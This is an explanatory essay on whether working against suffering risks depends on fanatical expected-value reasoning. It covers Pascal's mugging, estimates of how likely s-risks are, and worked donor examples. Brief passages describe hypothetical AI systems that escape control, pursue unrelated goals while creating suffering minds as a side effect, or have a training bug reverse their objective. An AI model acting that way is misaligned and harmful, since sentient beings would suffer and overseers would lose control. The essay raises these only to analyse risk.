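# Does Prioritizing Suffering Risks Depend on Fanatical Weighting of Tiny Probabilities?

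## Suffering risks, expected value and the charge of fanaticism

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Researchers discuss scenarios such as a permanent dictatorship that spreads into space, factory farming across many planets, and enormous populations of digital minds living in misery, if such minds can suffer. None of these scenarios is likely to happen exactly as described.

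A few people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited time and money, think that preventing such outcomes should come before most other causes. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a careers advice charity's profile of the field, put the number of people working explicitly on the problem at fewer than 50 worldwide.

Critics object that the argument for prioritizing suffering risks (s-risks) is a trick of arithmetic. A large enough harm, multiplied by even a minuscule probability, outweighs any ordinary good, so the conclusion depends on the size of the harm and hardly at all on the probability. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept this reasoning however small the probability gets. Whether the case for s-risks needs fanaticism is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

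### What counts as an s-risk

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, classified risks by two dimensions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed, scope (how many individuals an outcome would affect) and severity (how bad it would be for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope, while s-risks are extreme in both. Daniel defined them as risks of outcomes that would bring about "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

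This definition is wide because it counts only the suffering in a future, however much happiness that future also contains. Daniel gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, which would be a realized s-risk even if someone judged it worth having overall. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, agrees that mixed outcomes count as s-risks and reports that most authors include them.

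80,000 Hours observes that people often use "s-risk" more narrowly, to mean only outcomes so bad that human extinction would be better. The probability depends on the definition. 80,000 Hours thinks some future suffering is very likely, and that there could be far more of it than Earth has seen, but guesses that the chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome is very low, well below the chance of extinction itself. A critic who calls s-risks negligibly improbable therefore has to say which definition they are using.

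Daniel also defines s-risks more briefly, as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to all expected future suffering. This definition is less useful for judging the charge of fanaticism because a risk that makes up a significant share of expected future suffering already matters a great deal by definition, whereas the comparison with Earth's past leaves open how much weight an s-risk should get.

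### From large stakes to priority

The fact that s-risks are the worst kind of risk does not make them the first priority. Daniel warns against this inference, which assumes that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. That assumption is false because priority also depends on how probable a risk is, how much anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying. An s-risk with probability zero would deserve no effort, however terrible it would be.

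Expected value is the standard way to account for probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability and adding the products. An option whose outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … has the expected value p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. Expected value theory is the claim that one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. On this theory, a one-in-ten chance of sparing people 500 years of suffering has an expected value of 50 years spared, so it is worse than a certainty of sparing them 60.

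Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, breaks the case for priority into three premises:

- Longtermism: we should concentrate on the long-term future, because those who live later matter as much as those alive now and will, in expectation, vastly outnumber them.
- Suffering focus: preventing severe suffering should take precedence over other aims, such as ensuring a flourishing future. People can hold this on moral grounds, or because they expect the future to go badly.
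- Worst-case focus: the most effective way to reduce long-term suffering in expectation is to prevent particularly bad outcomes.

Baumann treats all three as matters of degree and accepts only moderate versions of them, and so concludes that further work on s-risks is valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

Baumann explains worst-case focus with a model of three possible futures. In a suffering-free future, technology and better morals have abolished severe suffering. In a continuing future, suffering remains at about today's level, with factory farms or their successors still running and wild animals still mostly without help. In a catastrophic future, an s-risk has come about. Worst-case focus is the claim that the gap between the continuing and catastrophic futures is so much larger than the gap between the continuing and suffering-free futures that preventing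 catastrophe comes first, even after allowing for its lower probability.

Suppose the continuing future contains m units of suffering and the catastrophic one contains M. Moving a small probability d from catastrophe to continuation prevents d × (M − m) units in expectation. Moving a small probability e from continuation to the suffering-free future prevents e × m. Work on the worst case therefore prevents more expected suffering whenever d/e is greater than m/(M − m). If the catastrophe contains a million times as much suffering as the continuing future, worst-case work prevents more as long as it shifts more than about a millionth as much probability as the alternative.

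Worst-case work can fail to meet even this low threshold. Because d cannot exceed the initial probability of catastrophe, it must be small if catastrophe is very improbable, and smaller still if catastrophe is hard to prevent. DiGiovanni (2023) says in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that worst-case focus assumes the worst outcomes are not so unlikely as to be irrelevant in practice. DiGiovanni adds that a fairly small set of factors, which people today can influence, must account for a large part of expected future suffering. Otherwise there would be no distinct catastrophe to prevent.

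The charge of fanaticism applies less to Baumann's other two premises, longtermism and suffering focus. Longtermism does raise the question of how likely it is that anything people do today has foreseeable effects centuries later, but the same question applies to every attempt to shape the far future, including attempts to make it happier. Suffering focus is partly a matter of values and partly a forecast about the future as a whole. A critic who objects to tiny probabilities of vast harms is mainly attacking worst-case focus.

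### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The complaint is named after Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, who argued that one should believe in God even if God's existence is improbable. Belief brings an infinite reward if God exists and only a finite loss if God does not. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so belief has the higher expected value however small the probability. One common reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who would reward only atheists, and that the infinite values for and against belief cancel out.

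Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, thought this reply was good enough against infinite stakes and built a case with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

Under the formal versions of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky had in mind, a hypothesis loses probability with every bit of information needed to describe it. Writing 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols, so the mugger can add victims while barely reducing the threat's credibility, and the expected number of deaths rises far more than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that would act on this calculation where a person would dismiss it, and he admitted that he could not satisfactorily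 explain what is wrong with it.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger without a gun offers Pascal a bargain: the wallet now, for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal can reasonably answer that the more money the mugger promises, the less likely the mugger is to have it. So the mugger claims magical powers and promises extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He values the wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, for an expected 100 days. Pascal values every extra day equally and is not averse to risk, so he finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

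This is a mugging because it combines a tiny probability, supported by little more than the mugger's word, with finite stakes that the mugger can raise until accepting the offer has the higher expected value. *Non-Negligible*, an essay on s-risks from the Center for Reducing Suffering, blurs the distinction between the mugging and Pascal's wager by having the mugger promise an infinite amount of money. According to the EA Forum's topic entry *Pascal’s mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability.

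Lewis (2022) notes in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of good has the same expected value as 10²⁰ units for certain, yet treating the two as equivalent is counterintuitive. So one may well be wary of anyone who argues that the long-term future is so vast that its probability hardly needs checking. Lewis does not extend this suspicion to risks of around one in a million, which people routinely insure against. Baumann grants that only a "fine line" separates taking expected values seriously from Pascalian reasoning. Daniel argues that worries about s-risks are not Pascalian because they rest on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world.

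Removing the magic is not enough by itself, however. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal's descendant for a pint in a pub, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and to realistic, if infinitesimal, chances that an everyday act will affect it.

### Fanaticism for gains and for losses

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism by comparing a safe option with a risky one. The safe option yields a value v for certain. The risky option yields a value V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero, however tiny, and every finite v, however large, some finite V makes the risky option better.

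Wilkinson's example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. The money can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the physics is the better donation under expected value theory. The payoff in this example is infinite, but the definition of fanaticism needs only finite payoffs.

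Since s-risks are about losses, the principle's mirror image matters more here. Russell (2021) calls it Negative Fanaticism in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. It says that for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, some finite loss y is so large that it is better to bear x for sure than to face y with probability p. Beckstead and Thomas call the same principle negative recklessness. Their example is a person who prefers 1,000 years of certain suffering to a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer time.

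Expected value theory implies this result if badness has no upper limit. The gamble is worse than the sure loss whenever p × y exceeds x, which is true for any y greater than x/p. For example, if every year of suffering is equally bad, x is 1,000 years and p is 10⁻¹², the gamble is worse for any y longer than 10¹⁵ years.

Russell divides the principle into two claims. The first, about value, is that some things are extremely good or bad. The second, about choice, is that an absurdly small chance of such a thing can justify a large sacrifice. A person can avoid fanaticism by rejecting either claim, for instance by holding that badness has a limit or that sufficiently small probabilities count as zero.

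Arguments of this form also appear outside thought experiments. Russell cites a 2003 calculation by Bostrom about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. By its most conservative estimate, lowering such a risk by 10⁻²⁴ would do more good than directly saving 100,000 lives.

### Three ways to spend the same money

To help test the charge, suppose a donor has three ways to spend a sum of money, and we measure the results in person-years of severe suffering. The figures are stipulated for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

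Option A surely prevents 10⁶ units, say by paying for a proven treatment for a painful disease.

Option B is work against s-risks. Suppose the probability that an s-risk of any kind comes about (the outcome probability) is 1%, and that the outcome would contain 10²⁰ units. The donation lowers the 1% by one part in a million, to 0.999999%. The reduction, 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, is the difference probability, the chance that this particular donation prevents the catastrophe.

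In option C, the mugging, a stranger promises to use magic to prevent 10⁴² units for the same money, and the donor gives the promise a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

| Option | Units at stake | Probability of making the difference | Expected units prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure relief | 10⁶ | 1 | 10⁶ |
| B: work against s-risks | 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹² |
| C: the mugging | 10⁴² | 10⁻³⁰ | 10¹² |

Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each had suffered severely for a hundred years, the total would be 10¹³ units, so the catastrophe in option B is at least ten million times as large as all human suffering to date. The stake in option C is 10²² times as large as the one in option B.

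B and C tie, and each beats A by a factor of a million. (Baumann claims no such margin for real work on s-risks.) On expected value alone, the donor has no reason to prefer B to C, and the critic can say that anyone who funds B for its expected value should be just as ready to pay the mugger. But B and C differ in the other columns. The donor who chooses B will almost certainly change nothing, but the catastrophe has a one in a hundred chance of happening, whereas the 10⁴² units in C are almost certainly the mugger's invention. The critic can reply that 10⁻⁸ is a tiny probability too, and that a donor should look at the chance of making a difference, however likely the catastrophe is.

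### When a case depends on fanaticism

A case for prioritizing suffering risks depends on fanaticism if it fails when we leave out either the tiniest probabilities or the most extreme stakes. In the example, the case for B fails when B no longer beats A.

This tests the argument, which may need much less than the theory people use to state it. Someone who compares B with A by expected value, and puts no limit on badness, uses a theory that entails fanaticism. But preferring B requires only that a 10⁻⁸ chance of preventing 10²⁰ units outweighs preventing 10⁶ for certain. A person can believe that and still turn down every gamble at 10⁻³⁰, because fanaticism is a claim about all probabilities, however small, and the choice of B involves just one. The mugger's case, by contrast, depends entirely on the remotest probabilities.

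An option can also depend on a fanatical gamble when its stated probability is not tiny. Suppose the 10²⁰ units in option B are an average over many possible catastrophes, and nearly all of the total comes from one that is extremely unlikely and extremely bad. Without that catastrophe, B would lose most of its expected value. If what remained fell below the expected value of A, the case for B would depend on fanaticism despite the 1% probability.

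To apply the test, we therefore estimate the outcome probability and then the difference probability. Next, we decide how much more a unit of extreme suffering should weigh than a unit of ordinary severe suffering, and check whether the rarest outcomes supply most of the total. We then compare the options again while ignoring small probabilities or capping badness, and once more under decision rules that allow for risk aversion. If the case for B fails at any step, we ask whether fanaticism is a fault at all.

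## How to judge the probability of astronomical suffering

The donor's example assumes a 1% chance that some kind of s-risk comes about, so the first step is to ask what a realistic probability would be. Researchers seldom give one. They usually compare the likelihood of s-risks with that of human extinction, and they seem to disagree more than they do because they define s-risks differently. Some use the wide definition, while others mean only the worst cases, or outcomes worse than extinction.

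### What researchers have said

Daniel, who uses the wide definition, argued in 2017 that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI. The most plausible s-risks, on this account, depend on artificial sentience (machines that can feel) and superintelligent AI, which would make other technologies possible, such as space settlement. People who worry about extinction from AI already take these possibilities seriously, so they don't need to believe in anything new to worry about s-risks.

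Astronomical suffering could arise without evil intentions. The first sentient machines might be unable to communicate, so people might make them suffer without noticing. An AI with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, might run simulations that contain suffering minds, or build worker programs that learn from pain as humans learn from touching a hot plate. Agents competing for the same resources might cause suffering as a tactic, even if all of them would rather avoid it.

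The argument shows that s-risks don't require anything exotic, but not that they are nearly as likely as extinction. To kill everyone, an AI must be powerful and out of control. To cause suffering on a cosmic scale as a side effect, it must also expand widely and use minds that can suffer, and nobody must have found it worthwhile to design the suffering out. If each of these three further conditions had an even chance, given an AI catastrophe, the s-risk would be one eighth as likely as the catastrophe. DiGiovanni points out that the last condition is especially uncertain. If it is very easy to design working minds that hardly suffer, s-risks from forced digital labour are unlikely by default.

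S-risks can also happen when AI stays under human control. A dictator could use an obedient AI to hold power forever, or a well-meaning civilization could fill other planets with wild animals. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance and leads to an s-risk one time in eight. That adds about 0.6 percentage points to the total probability of an s-risk. If 1% of the remaining futures contain an s-risk, they add another 0.95 points. With these invented numbers, most of the probability comes from futures in which AI never escapes control, and a comparison with AI extinction leaves them out.

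DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and mentions two general reasons to expect low probabilities: there is no direct evidence of s-risks, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. 80,000 Hours guesses that worse-than-extinction outcomes are very unlikely, and similarly suggests that agents tend to seek happiness and avoid suffering. But it also notes that a flourishing future may require more things to go right than a terrible one requires to go wrong.

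The point about goals is a stronger reason to doubt that someone will inflict suffering on purpose than to doubt that suffering will occur as a by-product. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, yet DiGiovanni reports that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

Daniel can be right that suffering on a cosmic scale is nearly as likely as extinction from AI, even if DiGiovanni and 80,000 Hours are right that the very worst outcomes are much less likely.

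The Center for Reducing Suffering gives no comparison and no number. In *Non-Negligible*, an unsigned essay from around the turn of 2025–26, it offers four reasons for thinking that the probability is too high to ignore:

- There are many separate pathways to an s-risk.
- The mechanisms are familiar: cruelty, indifference and natural processes have all caused mass suffering before.
- New technology keeps creating ways to cause harm that earlier generations could not have imagined, as nuclear weapons did.
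- Future populations could be so large that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of them would be astronomical.

The last reason supports the wide definition much better than the narrow one. Suppose a future civilization contains 10²⁰ person-years, of which one in 10,000 is a year of severe suffering. That makes 10¹⁶ person-years of severe suffering, a thousand times the earlier upper figure of 10¹³ for all human suffering to date. Yet 99.99% of life in this civilization is free of severe suffering, and few people would prefer extinction.

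The familiar mechanisms are evidence of how people might behave if they had the power to cause suffering on a cosmic scale, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will have that power. There are also trends toward less suffering. DiGiovanni cites improving human health, moral concern for a growing range of beings, and meat substitutes that may end the demand for animal farming.

### A rough estimate

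To turn Daniel's comparison into a number, we need an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. The usual source is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

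If s-risks were about as likely as that, the donor's 1% would be too low. But in a 2017 exchange about whether s-risks could be a million times worse than extinction, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than extinction. He found few of the proposed scenarios convincing apart from conflict between agents. Dividing the survey's median by 100 gives 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

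This figure is rough because it combines one person's ratio with other people's baseline, and baselines vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano's own estimate of AI doom as about 50%, which would make the s-risk 0.5%, or one in 200. It also reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Applying Christiano's ratio to those 3 points would make the s-risk 0.03%, or about one in 3,000.

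The survey's baseline also dates from October 2023, and concern among researchers may have grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The most recent forecasts of catastrophe still fall in a similar range. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

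None of these questions is about suffering. If everyone alive today died peacefully of old age while trillions of digital minds lived in misery, that would not count as a catastrophe under the institute's question. Even in 2025 and 2026, Christiano's remark remains one of the few available numerical estimates of the probability of s-risks.

Even so, we can see how much the uncertainty matters to the donor by recalculating option B, work against s-risks, with different outcome probabilities. The table shows the results. The stakes, the proportional reduction of one part in a million, and option A stay the same.

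| Outcome probability | Where it comes from | Difference probability | Expected units B prevents | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Same as the survey median for AI | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10¹² | 5,000,000 times |
| 1% | Original stipulation | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹² | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.05% | Survey median divided by 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 50,000 times |
| 0.000001% | Break-even point | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁶ | Equal |

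A hundredfold disagreement about the outcome probability leaves B far ahead. If nothing else changed, that probability would have to fall below one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) to reverse the ranking. Someone could reach that figure by arguing that an s-risk requires four independent events, each with a 1% chance. But that is a confident claim about the future, and it needs evidence as much as an estimate of 1% does. Lowering the outcome probability also lowers the difference probability, which matters to a donor who cares about the chance of achieving anything.

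### Many pathways, shared preconditions

The first reason in *Non-Negligible* is that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that only one of many pathways has to occur. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, we would still have to worry about animal farming on a cosmic scale and permanent authoritarian rule. So the total probability can be much higher than that of any single scenario.

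Suppose there are ten pathways to astronomical suffering, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. But if they are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them occur or none does, the chance is 0.1%.

The pathways are not independent. Suffering that far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history would require an enormous number of beings who can suffer, and so probably either space settlement or huge numbers of digital minds. DiGiovanni lists three risk factors that AI could bring about: space settlement, vast computing resources controlled by agents willing to cause suffering, and "lock-in", meaning that some set of values or institutions becomes permanent. The Center's two alternatives to digital minds, farming across many planets and a dictatorship across many planets, both need space travel, and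 both must last.

One exception is suffering that occurs naturally on other planets. If animals already exist there, their suffering doesn't depend on human technology, although we would need space travel to intervene.

How much do shared preconditions lower the total? Suppose that all ten pathways need the same precondition, which has probability c, and that they are independent once it is met. If each pathway still has a 0.1% chance overall, its chance given the precondition is 0.001/c. The chance that at least one occurs is then

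c × [1 − (1 − 0.001/c)¹⁰].

| Chance of the shared precondition | Chance of each pathway once it is met | Chance of at least one s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.96% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.65% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

A shared precondition substantially lowers the total probability of astronomical suffering only if the precondition is improbable and the pathways follow almost automatically once it is met. Space settlement does not look improbable, since 80,000 Hours thinks it is likely at some point if humanity survives and technology keeps advancing. Permanent lock-in is a better candidate for an improbable precondition because no human institution has ever come close to achieving it.

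Leaving out the precondition altogether is a more serious mistake. Someone who imagines a future full of spaceships and digital minds might give each of ten pathways a 0.1% chance in that future, for a total of 1%. That total then has to be multiplied by the chance of getting there. If that chance is 10%, the total falls to 0.1%, and if it is 1%, to 0.01%. Correlation between ten equally likely pathways can reduce the total by at most a factor of ten, but accounting for the precondition can reduce it by any amount.

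The disjunctive argument also cannot rescue pathways that are negligible to begin with. Ten pathways with a chance of one in a trillion each give at most one in 100 billion. Nor does it help to lengthen the list by dividing one pathway into several, because each part then gets only a share of the original probability. (What to do if every pathway falls below some cut-off, but their total does not, is a question about decision rules.)

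### Known mechanisms and invented threats

Daniel anticipated the comparison with Pascal and told the audience, "This is not Pascal's wager!" His reply resembles the objection to the wager that there are many possible gods. Pascal's hell comes from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and nothing makes it more probable than the alternatives, but evidence about the world can make some futures more probable than others.

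Hiller and Hasan, two philosophers, reply similarly to Pascal's mugging, proposing that we may discount a tiny chance of a great reward if there are many other, less noticeable chances of equal rewards for choosing differently. In option C, perhaps another magician will prevent just as much suffering if the donor refuses to pay the stranger. If the two chances are equal, they cancel and C has no advantage.

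With stakes this large, the two possibilities cancel out only if they are almost equally likely. C had an expected value of 10¹² units, so if paying were even 1% more likely than refusing to bring the reward, 10¹⁰ units would remain, 10,000 times what option A prevents. The mugger might say that a real person's promise is at least a slightly better reason to expect the reward than a magician you have just made up. The "many muggers" reply therefore works only if we don't have even a slight reason to favour either possibility.

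With s-risks, we have reasons to favour some hypotheses over others. Factory farming is evidence that people will tolerate immense suffering when it makes something cheaper. There is no comparable evidence of industries that accidentally produce immense happiness in the beings they use. DiGiovanni also describes a small, harmless case in which a training error reversed an AI's goal. Researchers at OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The same type of error in a powerful system with control over sentient beings could cause astronomical suffering.

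New evidence can also change these estimates. If scientists showed that computers cannot feel, the probability of digital suffering would fall almost to zero. Forecasters can estimate the probability of some early steps. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among them will have become authoritarian. That would still be far from a permanent dictatorship in space, but in 2040 we can check the forecast. By contrast, nothing we could observe before paying the mugger would test the 10⁻³⁰ in option C.

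So Daniel's contrast holds when we ask whether a catastrophe will happen, but it is less secure when we ask what a particular donation would do, because a project meant to prevent s-risks might also make them more likely.

### Weak evidence or small numbers?

If grounding is what separates s-risks from the mugging, perhaps a probability of any size is "Pascalian" when the evidence for it is weak. This test would differ from the one in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, where Lewis argued that risks of about one in a million or more should not raise Pascalian worries.

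In an election that affects N people, for example, the chance that one vote decides the result may be about 1 in N. As N grows, the number of people who benefit rises as fast as the chance falls. The expected benefit is therefore about the same in a town of 10,000 as in a country of a billion, and voting doesn't become a case of Pascal's mugging at any size. Similarly, if astronomers with excellent data calculated that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity from an asteroid, we could reasonably accept that number and compare it with the telescope's cost. We shouldn't trust an invented number in the same way, because it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

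One objection is that estimates of s-risks are weakly grounded too. The Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that we cannot calculate the probability, and 80,000 Hours says it does not know how likely s-risks are. Even Daniel claims only that reasoning from the available evidence "could in principle" show that the probability is not negligible. There are no past cases to count and no model like the astronomers'. People who study s-risks also tend to start from an outcome they fear and search for ways it could happen. Anyone who does this will find some, and may overestimate how likely they are.

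Agreement between estimates would not necessarily make them more reliable. When Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question about AI, the median answer was 10% and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat their training data, including published surveys of experts.

Still, weak evidence is not in itself a reason to choose a very low probability. Suppose someone finds 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% equally believable as the probability of the outcome. An expected-value calculation should use the average, which is about 0.34%. Almost all of that comes from the highest estimate, so the average is still about a third of the highest estimate even though the estimates span a factor of 10,000.

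This way of averaging can be abused, because anyone can propose a high estimate and ask us to give it some weight. If the 1% estimate has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and the true probability is otherwise near zero, the average is about 0.001%. How much weight the high estimate should get depends on the evidence for each step in the reasoning behind it.

For s-risks, that evidence is uneven. History strongly supports the claim that people tolerate suffering when it is useful to them and the victims have no voice. There is a reasonable case that technology could multiply the number of sentient beings. Whether digital minds could suffer is disputed. Daniel says that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle, while DiGiovanni calls the position controversial. There is little evidence for permanent lock-in. Taken together, the evidence makes a probability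 anywhere near 10⁻³⁰ hard to defend, but it is not enough to determine whether 1% or 0.01% is closer to the truth.

### Errors to watch for

It is easy to switch definitions partway through an argument. Someone estimates the probability of an s-risk in the wide sense, and then multiplies it by the amount of suffering in the very worst outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the formula that this violates. If L is the loss and E is the event that causes it, then

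E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E].

The expected loss is the probability of the event times the average loss when that event happens, and both factors must refer to the same event. Suppose wide s-risks have a 20% chance. This includes a 0.05% chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome with 10²⁰ units of suffering, and the other cases average 10¹⁶ units. The expected suffering is

0.0005 × 10²⁰ + 0.1995 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁶ units.

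Multiplying the 20% by 10²⁰ instead gives 2 × 10¹⁹, which is almost 400 times too high. A critic can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the 0.05% by 10¹⁶. The time horizon also matters, because a forecast that stops at 2100 leaves out most of the period in which an s-risk could begin.

Another error is to judge all s-risks by one vivid scenario. Daniel opened the 2017 talk with a story from the TV series *Black Mirror*, in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Daniel added that this scenario is virtually certain never to happen. Critics who dismiss s-risks because the story is absurd have ruled out only one scenario of many. The story can also mislead supporters, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less probable.

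Daniel cites research on cognitive biases to argue that we underestimate the probability of unprecedented events, because we judge probability by how easily examples come to mind. That may be true of people who have never thought about s-risks, but the same bias would lead people who have spent years inventing and discussing examples to overestimate the probability, since they can recall those examples very easily.

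Being unable to rule out an outcome also does not show that its probability is non-negligible. We cannot rule out that the mugger has magic powers. Almost anything logically possible has a probability above zero, but that probability could be 10⁻² or 10⁻³⁰. The title *Non-Negligible* makes the stronger claim, which has to rest on the essay's four reasons, because the fact that nobody can calculate the probability supports neither a high figure nor a low one. Whether a probability is negligible also depends on what is at stake and what else the money could do. For the donor choosing between A and B by expected value, an outcome probability of one in a million would still be a hundred times too high to neglect.

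## How to judge the chance that one's own effort matters

A donor can remove only part of a 1% chance of catastrophe. The probability that the donation makes the difference, or difference probability, is P × f, where P is the probability of the outcome and f is the fraction of P that the effort removes. In option B this is 10⁻⁸, so a critic can accept that a 1% chance is not remote and still object that the donation is very unlikely to make a difference.

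Nobody has measured f for work on s-risks, but there are rough estimates for a related problem. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important effects of our actions lie in the far future. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and guess that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such cases. Multiplying the two gives a difference probability of one in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 provides one hundred-thousandth of the money, so the difference probability for that donation is one in ten billion.

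It is reasonable to credit a small donor with a proportional share of the effect, even though $10,000 often changes nothing. Suppose an organisation hires one more researcher for every extra $100,000 it receives. Out of every ten $10,000 donations, nine have no effect and the tenth leads to a new hire. A donor who doesn't know which one theirs will be can expect to add, on average, a tenth of a researcher.

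### Everyday precautions

People often act on small probabilities without anyone calling them fanatics. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that wearing a helmet or a seatbelt is sensible. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer, yet airlines make every pilot practice handling engine failures. A voter in a US presidential election has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it.

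Defenders of long-term projects conclude that it is hard to find a rule against acting on small probabilities that excludes their work but permits voting, seatbelts and reactor safety. A critic who thinks the chance of success is more like 10⁻²⁰ disagrees with them about the facts, and settling that disagreement doesn't require a special theory of small probabilities.

Option B's probability is 100 times smaller than one in a million, a cautious threshold for Pascalian worries. That doesn't make B a Pascal's mugging, because probabilities below the threshold may also be acceptable, but B needs further defence.

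Asteroid defence might provide one. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012, lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100 spent. For the whole survey, that comes to about four in ten billion, well below the figure for option B, yet few people consider the survey a case of Pascal's mugging. However, a large asteroid could kill billions of people without causing extinction, so NASA had good reasons to fund the search that didn't depend on such tiny probabilities.

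*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 essay, objects that fastening a seatbelt sacrifices almost nothing, so it is more like picking up a lottery ticket from the ground than like giving up a proven charity. The donor who chooses B, by contrast, leaves 10⁶ person-years of severe suffering unrelieved.

A defender can reply that this sacrifice is tiny compared with the 10²⁰ units at stake. If wearing a seatbelt has a one-in-a-million chance of saving your life, it is worthwhile as long as the trouble is less than a millionth as bad as dying. By the same reasoning, B is worthwhile as long as the sacrifice is less than 10⁻⁸ of the stake, and it is only 10⁻¹⁴. But the seatbelt example involves only a small sacrifice, and the critic denies that the same arithmetic applies to large ones.

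### One donor or ten thousand?

The probability of making a difference also depends on whose effort we are judging. If 10,000 donors each fund an effort like option B and the effects add up, together they remove 1% of the risk.

| | One donation | 10,000 donations |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the risk removed | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| Difference probability | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected units prevented | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
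| Units option A would prevent for the same money | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| Ratio of B to A | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Pooling the donations raises the probability from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, past the one-in-a-million mark, although each donation does as much as before. People who compare expected values can ignore the grouping because the ratio stays the same, but anyone who objects to small probabilities as such has to decide whether to count the donor's probability or the group's.

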